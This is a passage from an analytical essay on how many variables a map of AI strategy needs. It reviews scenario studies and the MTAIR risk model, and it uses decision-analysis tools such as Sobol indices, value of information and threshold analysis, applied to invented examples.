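Kilian and colleagues scored pairs, grouped the scores and wrote scenarios around the groups. Their four scenarios are therefore not what remained after checking all 15 million cells. Their method is a reasonable way to explore possible futures, which was their aim, but it has drawbacks for building a strategy map from the results.

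The average of two likelihoods isn't the likelihood that both things happen. If two states each have a 50 per cent chance, the chance of getting both could be anything from zero to 50 per cent, but the average is always 50. The study's list of terms, *Definitions for Conditions*, ties the competitive takeoff to highly competitive race dynamics, so that takeoff fits badly with worldwide cooperation. Averaging would still give the pair a fairly high 0.46.

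The grouping also puts similar scores together. Fast takeoff had the highest impact rating, followed by an AI arms race and AI systems that seek influence, and all three ended up in *Emergence*. None of the four scenarios combines a fast takeoff with cooperation between states. That combination matters to someone choosing between decisive action and a cooperative process, because fast progress favours decisive action while states' willingness to cooperate favours the cooperative process.

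Finally, the survey had no questions about what anyone should do. Two futures can be equally likely and equally dangerous but call for opposite strategies, and grouping by likelihood and impact would put them together.

### Later attempts with fewer variables

More recent projects have started with fewer variables. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a research organisation that advises European policymakers, began its 2025 scenarios with 25 candidate variables. It kept nine that seemed to matter for policy and weren't mainly causes or effects of the others. These included alignment, the size of the American lead over China, the availability of powerful open models and an international safety agreement. CFG turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible combinations.

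Its researchers then judged pairs and triplets of answers. They describe four exclusions, which by themselves would reduce the 512 combinations to 210:

- They excluded an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments in a world where AI can't greatly speed up AI research, because they considered it unrealistic.
- They excluded worlds with neither automated AI research nor a reliable method of alignment, because alignment would be less critical there.
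- They excluded powerful open models without large-scale misuse. They didn't think this unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policy.
- They excluded worlds with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement, because they considered the three incompatible.

Excluding an early race is debatable. Sullivan and Feldman's map includes two worlds in which AI stays bounded and China races anyway, with different advice for each. Someone who started from CFG's reduced list would not consider worlds like these.

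CFG excludes one combination of three answers that a check of pairs would miss, because any two of them can go together. It defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow American lead as less than a year. But CFG seems to have assumed in its definitions that any national front-runner would be American. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, there would be a clear front-runner and the American lead would certainly be less than a year, so all three answers could be true.

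The British Government Office for Science followed a similar process for its first set of scenarios, created in 2023. It chose five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. According to its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), removing the implausible ones left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Dropping the other eight plausible combinations is sensible if the aim is to give civil servants a handful of futures for testing their policies. But a strategy map needs advice for those eight too, unless its maker can show that the advice for one of the chosen five would also suit them.

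### Merging cells that get the same advice

Two cells with the same recommendation can share an entry. In the invented two-variable map at the start, the recommendation in three of the four cells was "negotiate", so the table reduces to one rule: act alone if the leader is a year ahead and attack is easier, and otherwise negotiate. Sullivan and Feldman's advice on emergency mobilisation reduces similarly, because they would consider mobilisation in only one of their eight worlds.

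For CFG's worlds without automated research, merging would have been better than deleting. If alignment makes little difference there, one entry on the map can cover both answers. Deleting one answer suggests that it can't happen.

When a group disagrees about how finely to divide a variable, Ritchey recommends starting with the longer list of states, then merging neighbouring states if the analysts have judged them identically throughout. A strategy map can likewise merge neighbouring states if the advice for them never differs. For example, if the advice is always the same for a six-month lead and a nine-month lead, the map doesn't need to separate them.

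Merging cells saves the reader more work than it saves the map maker. The map maker has to decide the advice for each cell before finding that two cells agree, so a map with 239 surviving cells and three strategies still needs 717 ratings. The map maker can avoid these ratings only if there is a general reason why a variable can't affect the choice.

A merged map is also harder to change. Suppose a map compares racing with negotiating, and negotiating is better whether or not inspectors can detect cheating, so the map maker merges those two cases. If someone later proposes a treaty that depends on inspections, the advice will differ between the two cases, and the map maker will have to go back to the original cells.

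The merged entry can also hide how firm the advice is. Negotiating might be far better than the alternative in one cell and barely better in another, where a small change in the evidence would reverse the advice. CFG accepted some loss of this kind when it grouped its remaining combinations into ten narratives. It checked whether each variation changed what a scenario meant for decisions, and acknowledged that some finer distinctions disappeared. It later restored at least one after feedback from its experts. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but it added a second ending in which the rivalry continues for years without war, because the two endings call for different policies.

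### Asking the questions in order

A map can be a decision tree instead of a table. The reader considers one variable at a time, and each answer determines the next question. An official considering emergency mobilisation under Sullivan and Feldman's scheme could first ask whether superintelligence is coming. If it isn't, the official can stop. If it is, the official asks whether rivals can easily copy it, and needs to ask whether China is racing only if they can't. This tree has four endings, compared with the table's eight cells.

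Branching reduces the number of combinations much more when there are more variables. Suppose that each of seven variables has three states, two of which end the branch while the third leads to the next variable. The tree then has 15 endings, compared with 2,187 cells in the full table. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) similarly identifies six constraints on future AI, including limits on its ability to improve its own structure, as possible branch points towards four scenarios, whereas six separate yes-or-no questions would make 64 cells.

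Each endpoint of a tree is a block of merged cells, so a tree has the drawbacks of merging and some of its own. A tree suits only one decision at a time. A tree for export controls should begin with how easy copying is, so an official who also handles mobilisation would need a second tree for that. Sullivan and Feldman's table of eight worlds works for both decisions.

A tree also works best when the user can answer the early questions. Someone who doesn't know whether superintelligence is coming has to follow both branches, and someone who is unsure about every question explores most of the tree. Putting the easiest questions first helps, but the variable that would remove the most branches may be one nobody can observe yet, such as alignment difficulty.

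The greatest risk is that a branch is not divided further when an important variable remains. The Government Office for Science's 2026 update has six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, which would make 15,625 combinations. It presents five scenarios, grouped first by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Two scenarios cover slower progress and two cover continued progress, and each pair differs in matters such as security and the effect on jobs. Only one covers take-off, and in it AI systems are misaligned, the United States and China are in an arms race, and developers neglect safety. The update therefore has no take-off scenario in which alignment succeeds or the two governments cooperate, although either could change which strategy is best.

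## Whether more detail makes a model more accurate

Merging cells and asking questions in order make a long map easier to use, but they don't show whether the extra variables were worth including. A longer map can describe the world more faithfully and still lead to worse advice. Statisticians can explain fairly exactly how this happens in forecasting, and much of the case for using few variables depends on that explanation.

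### Bias, variance and noise

The expected squared error of a statistical prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose someone could build the same model many times, each time from a fresh sample of data. Bias is how far the average of its predictions would be from the truth. Variance is how widely the predictions would scatter around that average. Noise is variation in the outcome that no model could predict.

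An extra variable usually reduces bias, because the model can represent more of what matters. But it also adds another quantity to estimate from the same data, which raises the variance.

In an invented example, treaties with inspections last two years longer on average than treaties without them, and individual treaties vary around the average with a standard deviation of six years. A forecaster knows the average for treaties without inspections and wants to predict how long a new treaty with inspections will last. A model that leaves out inspections predicts two years too few, so its squared bias is 4. A model that includes them has no bias, but the forecaster has to estimate their effect from past treaties that had them. With four such treaties, the variance of that estimate is 36 ÷ 4 = 9, so the simpler model predicts better. With nine, the two models are equally accurate, and with sixteen,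 the variance falls to 2.25 and the more detailed model predicts better.

Inspections matter just as much with four cases as with sixteen, so the fact that a variable matters isn't enough reason to include it in a model.

### A penalty for extra parameters

That calculation used the true effect of inspections, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its fit to old data. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, used his result to explain why simpler theories can predict better. Each model gets a score, and higher is better:

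log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed data at its best-fitting parameter values. Each adjustable parameter lets the model fit some of the noise in that data. On average, this raises the log-likelihood of the observed data by half a unit and lowers that of new data by half a unit, so the correction subtracts one unit per parameter.

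Suppose a model with three parameters has a log-likelihood of −50 and a model with seven has −47. The larger model fits the old data better, but subtracting the number of parameters gives scores of −53 for the smaller model and −54 for the larger, so the smaller one should predict new data slightly better. Simplicity matters in this argument only because it affects prediction. As data accumulate, a real difference in fit grows while the penalty stays the same, so the larger model eventually scores higher if it is closer to the truth.

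Nobody can compute this score for a map of AI strategy, because the log-likelihood requires a record of outcomes, and no country has yet chosen between decisive action and a cooperative process for advanced AI and lived through the result. Researchers could use Akaike's method on some of the inputs, for example to compare models of how many months rivals take to match a new AI system, since rivals have done this many times. This would help a user tell which state diffusion is in, but it wouldn't test the map's advice for that state.

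A looser version of the argument probably does apply. Experts who fill in a map's cells by judgment make errors, and different experts make different ones. This scatter resembles variance, and it is likely to grow as the cells multiply and each one gets less thought. But nobody knows how large it is compared with the bias from leaving a variable out. The theory therefore explains how an extra variable could make a map less accurate, but it can't show whether any particular variable does.

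### Wider estimates from more detailed models

Other fields also use models that nobody can check against outcomes, for instance to forecast a new epidemic. *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) examines how adding detail affects such models.

There are two ways to count a model's "effective dimensions". One is the number of influential parameters, meaning those that each account for more than 5 per cent of the variation in the output, alone or together with others. The other is the number of parameters that have to be considered jointly to explain 99 per cent of that variation. This second count is one if the effects simply add up, and at least two if the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another.

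Interactions between inputs can make a model's output less certain as more inputs are added. If each input is independently uncertain by 30 per cent, the sum of three equal inputs is uncertain by about 17 per cent and the sum of seven by 11 per cent, because the errors partly cancel. The product of three such inputs is uncertain by about 54 per cent, and the product of seven by 91 per cent.

Puy and colleagues generated more than two million artificial models by randomly combining 13 types of curve. Uncertainty tended to rise with the number of parameters and the order of their interactions. It still rose when they held the number of parameters at 15 and added only interactions, but adding parameters without adding interactions didn't necessarily increase it.

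Puy and colleagues then examined working models, including one that follows radioactive material from a waste repository into a protective buffer, the surrounding rock and people's drinking water. The number of influential parameters rises from one to two, then five, then six along the way, and uncertainty increases most between the buffer and the rock. They therefore advise regulators to limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer, which the model can estimate fairly well, instead of the dose that people receive. They also compared three models of Covid-19. The most detailed, which distinguished several vaccination strategies, gave the most uncertain results. They preferred the moderately detailed one for questions about vaccination and the simplest for the general course of infections.

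But the study measured how widely the estimates spread, and a narrow estimate can be wrong. In another of its examples, a modeller estimating how much water a crop needs has to choose among about 50 equations for evaporation, and two of the most popular can give answers that differ by a factor of two or more. Treating the choice as uncertain made the final estimate much wider. Puy and colleagues criticise modellers who pick one equation, because they get a narrower estimate with no better reason to believe it. They summarise their position as "model responsibly" and reject "simple is beautiful".

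*How a quest for mathematical truth and complex models can lead to useless scientific predictions*, a Conversation article about the study, puts the burden of proof on modellers who say that detail makes estimates more accurate. That is reasonable for anyone who expects a map with more variables to give more precise advice, but the burden of proof is a weaker reason to leave a variable out. Adding alignment difficulty to the invented two-variable map, for example, would rightly make its advice to act alone less certain.

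### Simple rules against regression

When outcomes are known, researchers can directly test how accurate simple models are. Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published the best-known test in 1999. *Model complexity*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes how they compared simple rules with multiple regression in 20 environments, including school dropout rates and the fertility of fish. Each method used a list of clues to predict which of two cases ranked higher, such as which of two schools had more dropouts.

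Take The Best, one of the simple rules, goes through the clues in order of how reliable each has been and uses only the first one that distinguishes the two cases. Another rule gives every clue the same weight and adds them up. Multiple regression estimates a separate weight for each clue. On data that the methods hadn't seen before, Take The Best was right 71 per cent of the time, equal weighting 69 per cent and regression 68 per cent. But regression fit the original data better than Take The Best, according to Exploring Economics, a teaching website.

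Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) think researchers tend to overlook results like these because of a "bias bias", a habit of trying to eliminate bias while paying little attention to variance. One of their examples is a rule that treats a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. The rule is probably quite biased, but a company using it has only one number to estimate.

Regression lost the contest by only three percentage points, though, which suggests that ignoring information often doesn't reduce accuracy and that using all of it reduces accuracy only slightly. In 1975 Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out that equal weights typically do at least as well as regression when a linear model explains no more than about half the variation in the outcome and the clues overlap. Regression should do better when outcomes are more predictable, the clues are separate and there are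 plenty of past cases. A rule can also be too simple. Minimalist, a version of Take The Best that checks the clues in random order, did poorly in the same contest.

Take The Best works because someone has learned from past cases which clue to check first. Someone mapping AI strategy has no such record, so they must rely on theory to decide, for example, to keep lead size as a variable and drop verification. If the theory is poor, the map may perform more like Minimalist, which checks clues in random order.

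Equal weighting requires knowing only whether each variable predicts a higher or lower outcome. But it uses every variable, so its success is evidence for a long list of variables with crude weights rather than for a short map. It also doesn't work for a variable whose effect can reverse, as the effect of a long lead may when alignment is hard.

### Sloppy models

Physicists have found that models with dozens of parameters can often predict well even when most of the parameters are very uncertain, which is another reason to hope that a few quantities are enough. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), by Mark Transtrum, Benjamin Machta, James Sethna and colleagues, explains how this is possible.

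The method starts with the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive a model's output is to its parameters. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how much the output changes when that combination changes. In a "sloppy" model, a few eigenvalues are large and most are very small. A small change in a combination with a large eigenvalue, called "stiff", alters the model's behaviour, while even a large change in the other combinations, called sloppy, makes little difference.

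Lead size and takeoff speed illustrate this. In the earlier example, a six-month lead with capability doubling every year made the leader's systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. A one-month lead with doubling every two months gives the same ratio, because the ratio is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time). The lead divided by the doubling time is a stiff combination. Changing both in the same proportion leaves the ratio unchanged, which is an extreme case of sloppiness.

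*Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) reports sloppiness in models from biology, a quantum-mechanical calculation and a simple sum of 48 exponentials, and suggests that it is universal in nonlinear models with many parameters. If that is right, a realistic model of AI strategy would presumably be sloppy too.

There is some reason to expect a strategy map to be sloppy, meaning that its results depend mostly on a few combinations of its variables. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) examines two standard physical models, one of hopping particles and one of magnetism, and finds that they are sloppy only when they are observed coarsely, for example by waiting several time steps between observations. A strategy map is also coarse, because it is used only to judge which of two or three options is better. Its variables also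 overlap, and redundancy between parameters is one suggested cause of sloppiness.

Even so, knowing that a few combinations of parameters matter most is of limited help to a map maker, because those combinations can involve many variables. According to *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology*, these "stiff" combinations involve almost all the parameters in biological models. Someone who knows that only the ratio of lead to doubling time matters still has to estimate both. There may also be no natural point at which to stop adding variables. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) notes that the eigenvalues are spaced roughly evenly, which makes it hard to separate relevant parameters from irrelevant ones.

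The more serious difficulty is that sloppy models predict well only when the prediction depends on the same stiff combinations as the data. The ratio of lead to doubling time determines how far ahead the leader is, but whether the leader has time to negotiate a treaty depends on the length of the lead itself. Six months might be enough, and one month almost certainly isn't. Nobody has equations for AI strategy or outcomes to fit them to, so nobody can say which combinations are stiff for the decision that matters. The physics makes it more plausible that some short description would work, but it doesn't show which one.

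### What a short map can get wrong

The main argument for completeness is also statistical. If a model leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with an included one, the included variable's estimated effect will also reflect the missing variable's effect. This bias equals the missing variable's effect multiplied by how much that variable changes with the included one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that easier attack adds 3 points to the case for decisive action and hard alignment subtracts 5. Suppose also that alignment is hard in 90 per cent of the worlds where attack is easier and in 10 per cent of the others. Someone who compares the two kinds of world without considering alignment will find that easier attack changes the case by 3 − 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −1 point, so it seems to be a slight reason against decisive action. But for a leader who knows that alignment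 is easy, it adds 3 points in favour.

More data would reduce variance but not this bias. Still, −1 is the right average for someone who knows nothing about alignment. Leaving the variable out mainly harms users who have some evidence about it or could change it.

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a hiker who carefully adjusts a route by compass, then notices that the magnet has come loose and all the fine adjustments were pointless. A crucial consideration is an idea or argument that would similarly overturn, rather than just refine, a conclusion about where to direct one's efforts.

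These can come in long sequences. Bostrom considers whether to fund nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules:

1. It could bring great benefits in medicine and energy, so fund it.
2. It could also produce terrible weapons, so don't.
3. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will develop it, so fund it.
4. Responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare, so don't.
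5. Nobody will prepare seriously until a large project exists, and a project that starts early will take longer, so fund it now.
6. Superintelligent AI could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, so oppose the funding.
7. Opposition would alienate scientists whose help matters more, so don't oppose it.

Bostrom sees no reason to think the sequence ends there. Similar reasoning could apply to a government deciding whether to race for advanced AI. If the fourth step were sound, a government relying on a map that stopped at the third would confidently make the wrong choice.

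But the example also counts against long maps. Someone who works through five considerations gives the same advice as someone who stops at the first, and a sixth would reverse that advice again. Adding considerations one at a time doesn't bring the advice steadily closer to the truth, so a map with six of seven crucial variables isn't necessarily better than a map with three.

Bostrom responds by looking for a simple rule. A chess player can't calculate every line to the end, so the player looks some moves ahead and then judges the position by rough signs such as how many pieces each side has. For large moral decisions, Bostrom suggests maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, though only as a rule of thumb. People should probably search widely for considerations, but the rule they finally use can still be short.

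Adding detail to a model also doesn't make up for a missing variable. In an online discussion about estimating the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Krys defended a model that asks experts many narrow questions and combines the answers, because experts had found narrow questions easier. A critic replied that the model left out effects that could massively change the total, such as attackers multiplying once attacks became profitable. Dividing the existing questions more finely wouldn't add those effects. Likewise, splitting lead size into ten states instead of three on a strategy map wouldn't show whether the leader can control its systems.

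### Giving up precision

The biologist Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that a model can't, in practice, be as general, realistic and precise as possible all at once. A fully realistic model of an ecosystem would have too many parameters to measure, and its equations would be too hard to solve or understand. Modellers therefore have to sacrifice one of the three. They can give up generality by studying one situation closely, or realism by using simple equations that give exact answers under unrealistic assumptions. Levins preferred to give up precision, keeping the model general and realistic but settling for qualitative answers, such as whether a quantity rises or falls.

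On this view, how many variables a map should have depends partly on what kind of answer it should give. Sullivan and Feldman give up generality, since their map is for American policymakers. Martin, Bullock and Katzke give up precision, because their heat map mainly shows which way a preference should move. A map with seven variables might be manageable if it showed only which way each one pushes, but unmanageable if it had to give a firm choice in every cell. However, showing only directions doesn't settle a case in which two variables push opposite ways.

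Levins's partial remedy for unrealistic assumptions was to build several models that simplify the world differently and see whether they lead to the same conclusion. If a map based on diffusion and a map based on alignment difficulty both support the same policy, that result is less likely to be due to something either map leaves out. Agreement is weaker evidence if both maps leave out the same thing.

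### MTAIR, a large map

In the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), researchers tried to be comprehensive. The project began with a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. A team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander set out to extend the diagram and turn it into a model that could calculate probabilities. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the work for one year, and volunteers from outside the laboratory also took part.

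Each node in the model is a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the probability of the second. The nodes form modules, many of them with their own internal diagrams. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes the main ones. They cover:

- what analogies, such as human evolution, suggest about AI
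- the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence
- whether progress after that would be gradual or sudden
- whether training could produce a system that pursues goals of its own
- how much various kinds of safety research would help
- how humans could lose control

MTAIR's main outputs are the probabilities of different catastrophes. The team also hoped that decision-makers would use it to see, for example, how the value of a line of safety research changes if computer hardware improves faster. The model has many variables but no table of recommended actions, and it is best suited to finding where people disagree.

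One heading in the team's introduction to the project reads "The Model is (Already) Wrong". In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post about gathering expert opinion, the team describes long-term forecasting in this field as extremely unreliable, though decisions still require best guesses. The team planned to include "meta-uncertainties" in the model, such as doubts about forecasting in general and about the model's structure.

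Gathering the numbers was difficult from the start because experts disagreed about the meaning of basic terms, so two people could answer the same question about different things. The team therefore began by asking people to sort cards with AI terms into groups and explain their choices. When it wrote the post, it had tried this only internally. The team also acknowledged that the conceptual map might prove more valuable than the numbers. The 2022 summary report describes an initial version of the software that can take in probability estimates, but not a model that gives tested advice.

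Valentin Jakob Meyer took up the idea in a 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer estimates that turning one argument into a formal model takes 200 to 400 expert-hours. The models started going out of date as soon as they were finished, updating them meant rebuilding most of their structure, and using them required specialised software. Meyer credits MTAIR with showing that complicated arguments about AI risk can be formalised.

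MTAIR is only one case, and a project with a year of funding and many volunteers can stall for reasons unrelated to the size of its model. One of its contributors, Sammy Martin, later co-wrote the heat map with just two variables, but that map had a different purpose. Meyer proposes having language models extract the claims and probabilities from written arguments and assemble the network automatically. This could solve the problems of building the network by hand and keeping it current, and AI systems have become much more capable since the thesis. But it wouldn't supply outcomes to test the network against, and the probabilities would still be the guesses of whoever wrote the original arguments.

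## How to test whether a variable changes the choice

A model of catastrophic risk such as MTAIR's can show which variables affect the risk most. Someone choosing a strategy needs to know which variables would change what they should do, which may be different ones.

Switzerland had three candidate sites for an underground nuclear waste store, and one criterion was the risk that erosion would expose the store within a million years. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model of that risk. One uncertain input is the rate of uplift, or how fast the rock is rising. Faster uplift makes exposure more likely at all three sites, so this input has a large effect on the forecast. But one site has the lowest risk at every plausible rate, so learning the true rate wouldn't change which site is best. The same is true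 of every other uncertain input in the model, so more research might have improved the risk estimate but wouldn't have changed the choice on this criterion.

Outcome sensitivity is how much a variable changes how well things go, and decision sensitivity is how much it changes which option is best. Uplift has high outcome sensitivity but no decision sensitivity. Decision sensitivity is the better test of whether a variable belongs on a map, and Maas's definition of a strategic parameter already requires it.

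### Starting from the choice

An early attempt to apply this test to AI was informal. Tobias Baumann (2017), in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, began with five common questions: when general AI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, how well the AI's goals will match human values, what design it will have, and whether it will act as a single agent or be spread out like an economy. Baumann then picked one choice, whether people worried about AI should do technical or non-technical work, and asked how the answers would affect it. They do so through three intermediate questions:

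- Is it centrally important to solve the control problem, which is how to make superintelligent AI act in accordance with human values?
- How much technical safety work will other people do anyway?
- How clearly can anyone foresee what advanced AI will look like?

Technical work, for example, is more attractive if takeoff is fast. A fast takeoff makes uncontrolled AI more likely and leaves less time for non-technical efforts to work. A slow takeoff gives companies and governments time to invest heavily in safety, so an extra technical researcher adds less. If AI resembles an economy, there is no single agent to control, and non-technical work looks better.

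This approach can turn up better variables than the ones it started with. Nobody can observe takeoff speed in advance, but we can count how many people work on AI safety. If takeoff speed mattered to the choice mainly through that number, a map could use the number instead.

But Baumann gives no scores or probabilities, which a map maker needs to say how much each variable matters. Without them, the method can't settle a case in which the answers to the intermediate questions support opposite choices. For example, if the control problem is central but nobody can foresee what AI will look like, the first answer favours technical work and the second counts against it. Baumann leaned towards a slow takeoff, long timelines and economy-like AI, and was therefore mildly sceptical of technical work on the control problem, though without much confidence in those views.

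### A worked example

Suppose a leading country has to choose between decisive action and a cooperative process. Alignment is easy with probability 0.5 and verification works with probability 0.4, independently of each other. Each option gets a score from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Alignment | Verification | Probability | Decisive action | Cooperative process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
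| Easy | Works | 0.2 | 70 | 80 |
| Easy | Fails | 0.3 | 70 | 40 |
| Hard | Works | 0.2 | 20 | 60 |
| Hard | Fails | 0.3 | 20 | 30 |

A third variable is society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. High and low resilience are equally likely; high resilience adds 15 points to both options, and low resilience subtracts 15. On average, decisive action scores 45 and the cooperative process scores 49, so a leader who can't learn anything more should choose the cooperative process.

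### Which variables drive the outcome

The mathematician Ilya Sobol developed a widely used way to measure outcome sensitivity. The first-order Sobol index of a variable X is

Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the outcome, here the score of the cooperative process. E[Y|X] is the average outcome for a given state of X, and Var is the variance. The index is the share of the outcome's variance that fixing X would remove, on average.

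The process scores 70 on average if verification works and 35 if it fails. The variance of those averages is 0.4 × 0.6 × 35² = 294. The total variance of the process's score is 574, so verification explains 51 per cent of it. The same calculation gives 39 per cent for resilience and 9 per cent for alignment.

The remaining 1 per cent comes from an interaction, because working verification adds 40 points if alignment is easy and only 30 if it is hard. The total Sobol index includes a variable's interactions:

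1 − Var(E[Y|all variables except X]) / Var(Y)

The total indices are 52 per cent for verification, 39 per cent for resilience and 10 per cent for alignment. They add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because the interaction counts towards both variables involved.

Analysing only the recommended option can hide a variable that affects the choice. A map maker who had room for two variables and went by these indices would keep verification and resilience and mistakenly drop alignment difficulty. Resilience can't affect the choice, because it changes both scores by the same amount. Alignment difficulty barely affects the process but changes the score of decisive action by 50 points, which accounts for 74 per cent of that option's variance.

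Sobol indices work better when applied to the difference between the two scores. Alignment then explains 52 per cent of the variance, verification 47 per cent and resilience none. But even a variable that explains most of this variance may not matter to the choice. If one option is 50 points ahead on average and a variable moves the gap up or down by 10, the same option always wins.

### What it is worth to learn a variable

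A direct measure of decision sensitivity is the value of information, the expected gain from learning a variable's state before choosing. (Some forecasting studies use the term for the expected change in a belief.) The decision analyst Ronald Howard discussed the idea in 1966 in terms of "clairvoyance", as if the decision-maker could ask someone who knows the answer. The value of information about X is

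E[max over a of E(U|a,X)] − max over a of E(U|a)

Here a is an option and U is its score. The first term is the average result if the decision-maker learns X and then picks the best option. The second is the result if they choose without learning X.

In the example, a leader who learns nothing chooses the process and expects 49 points. If alignment is easy, decisive action scores 70 and the process scores 56, so a leader who learns this switches and gains 14 points. If alignment is hard, the process is still better, by 42 to 20, so a leader who learns this gains nothing. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, so learning whether alignment is easy or hard is worth 0.5 × 14 = 7 points.

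If verification works, the process scores 70 and decisive action scores 45, so the choice stays the same. If verification fails, decisive action scores 45 and the process scores 35, so switching gains 10 points. The probability of failure is 0.6, so learning whether verification works is worth 6 points, while learning about resilience is worth nothing.

| Variable | Share of variance in the process's score | Chance that learning it changes the choice | Value of learning it |
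|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 9% | 50% | 7 points |
| Verification | 51% | 60% | 6 points |
| Resilience | 39% | 0% | 0 points |

Verification is more likely than alignment to change the choice, but it is worth slightly less because the change brings a smaller gain. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, pointed out that the usual measures of sensitivity in medical decisions were based only on how likely a decision was to change. Because the resulting gain was often small, these measures could greatly exaggerate how sensitive a decision was. The value of information accounts for both the chance of a change and the size of the gain.

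It can also show that the most useful facts concern an option that doesn't currently look best. Straub and colleagues give the example of three systems for protecting against a hazard, which cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The middle one is best on average, but learning its exact strength is worth only about €81,000. Learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth €459,000, because that system may turn out to be strong enough. Similarly, alignment matters in the worked example mostly through its effect on decisive action, which doesn't currently look like the best option.

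Outcome sensitivity and decision sensitivity coincide in one special case. Suppose a government must choose a number, such as how many inspectors to hire, and its loss grows with the square of the distance from the number it turns out to need. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, show that a variable's share of the value of perfect information then equals its first-order Sobol index. This makes the index a reasonable guide to decisions about quantities. It can be misleading for the choice between decisive action and a cooperative process, because those options don't lie on a numerical scale.

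### How much a second variable adds

Learning both whether alignment is easy and whether verification works is worth 9 points, not 13. The leader would then choose decisive action only if alignment is easy and verification fails, and would average 58.

The leader averages 49 points with a map that has no variables, 56 with one that has only alignment, and 58 with one that has both alignment and verification. Verification adds 6 points by itself but only 2 to a map that already includes alignment. If the extra cells led the map maker to make mistakes that lowered the leader's average by more than 2 points, the shorter map would be better.

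In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) call pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less once the others are known. A barometer and a cloudy sky both help someone decide whether to take an umbrella, but each is less useful to someone who has already checked the other. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure the value of new information by how much it could improve on the information a person's decisions already reflect. A map maker can likewise judge each proposed variable by how much it adds to the current map. How valuable a variable seems depends on when it is added, so one that adds little at the end isn't necessarily a worse choice than those already there.

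### How far the odds must move

Threshold analysis is a simpler test. It finds how far a probability has to move before a different option becomes best.

If p is the probability that alignment is easy, decisive action scores 20 + 50p and the process scores 42 + 14p. The scores are equal when p is 22/36, or about 61 per cent, and the leader should switch to decisive action if p is higher. If q is the probability that verification works, the process scores 35 + 35q and decisive action scores 45 whatever q is. The leader should switch if q is below 10/35, or about 29 per cent. Resilience has no threshold, because no change in its probability would affect the choice.

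Thresholds are useful because the user doesn't need a precise probability. A government that puts the chance of easy alignment somewhere between 30 and 55 per cent has no need to narrow its estimate, because the whole range is on the same side of the threshold. People who disagree can also use the threshold to check whether their disagreement affects the choice. Advisers at 20 and 55 per cent should recommend the same option, while advisers at 58 and 64 per cent should recommend different ones, even though their estimates are closer together.

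Resolving an uncertainty can be worth much less when a decision is far from the threshold at which another option becomes better. Straub and colleagues studied a proposed basin in Bavaria that would hold back floodwater from the Danube. In an intermediate version of their model, the basin cost about €42 million and was expected to prevent about €48 million of damage, so building it was modestly better than doing nothing. Uncertainty about indirect damage explained 34 per cent of the variance in the net benefit, a share known as the Sobol index, and resolving that uncertainty was worth about €215,000. They then lowered the discount rate, which determines how much less future benefits count than present ones, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected net benefit rose to about €28 million, and the value of resolving the uncertainty fell to practically zero. The Sobol index stayed the same,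 even though it was calculated for the difference between building the basin and doing nothing.

Each threshold assumes that the other probabilities stay fixed. The process still wins if the chance of easy alignment rises from 50 to 56 per cent, or if the chance of working verification falls from 40 to 34 per cent. But if both happen, decisive action wins by 48 to 47.7. Reporting only the separate thresholds of 61 and 29 per cent would make the recommendation look safer than it is.

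### Variables that matter only together

Suppose two governments will each adopt one of two incompatible inspection systems, with even odds and independently of each other. A treaty scores 100 if their systems match and 0 if they don't. Acting alone always scores 55.

Without any information, the treaty has a 50 per cent chance of success and an expected score of 50, so acting alone, which scores 55, is better. Learning which system one government will adopt is worth nothing, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not, and the treaty's expected score remains 50. Learning both systems makes it possible to choose the treaty if they match, which scores 100, and to act alone if they don't, which scores 55. The average is 77.5, so learning both is worth 22.5 points more than acting alone without the information.

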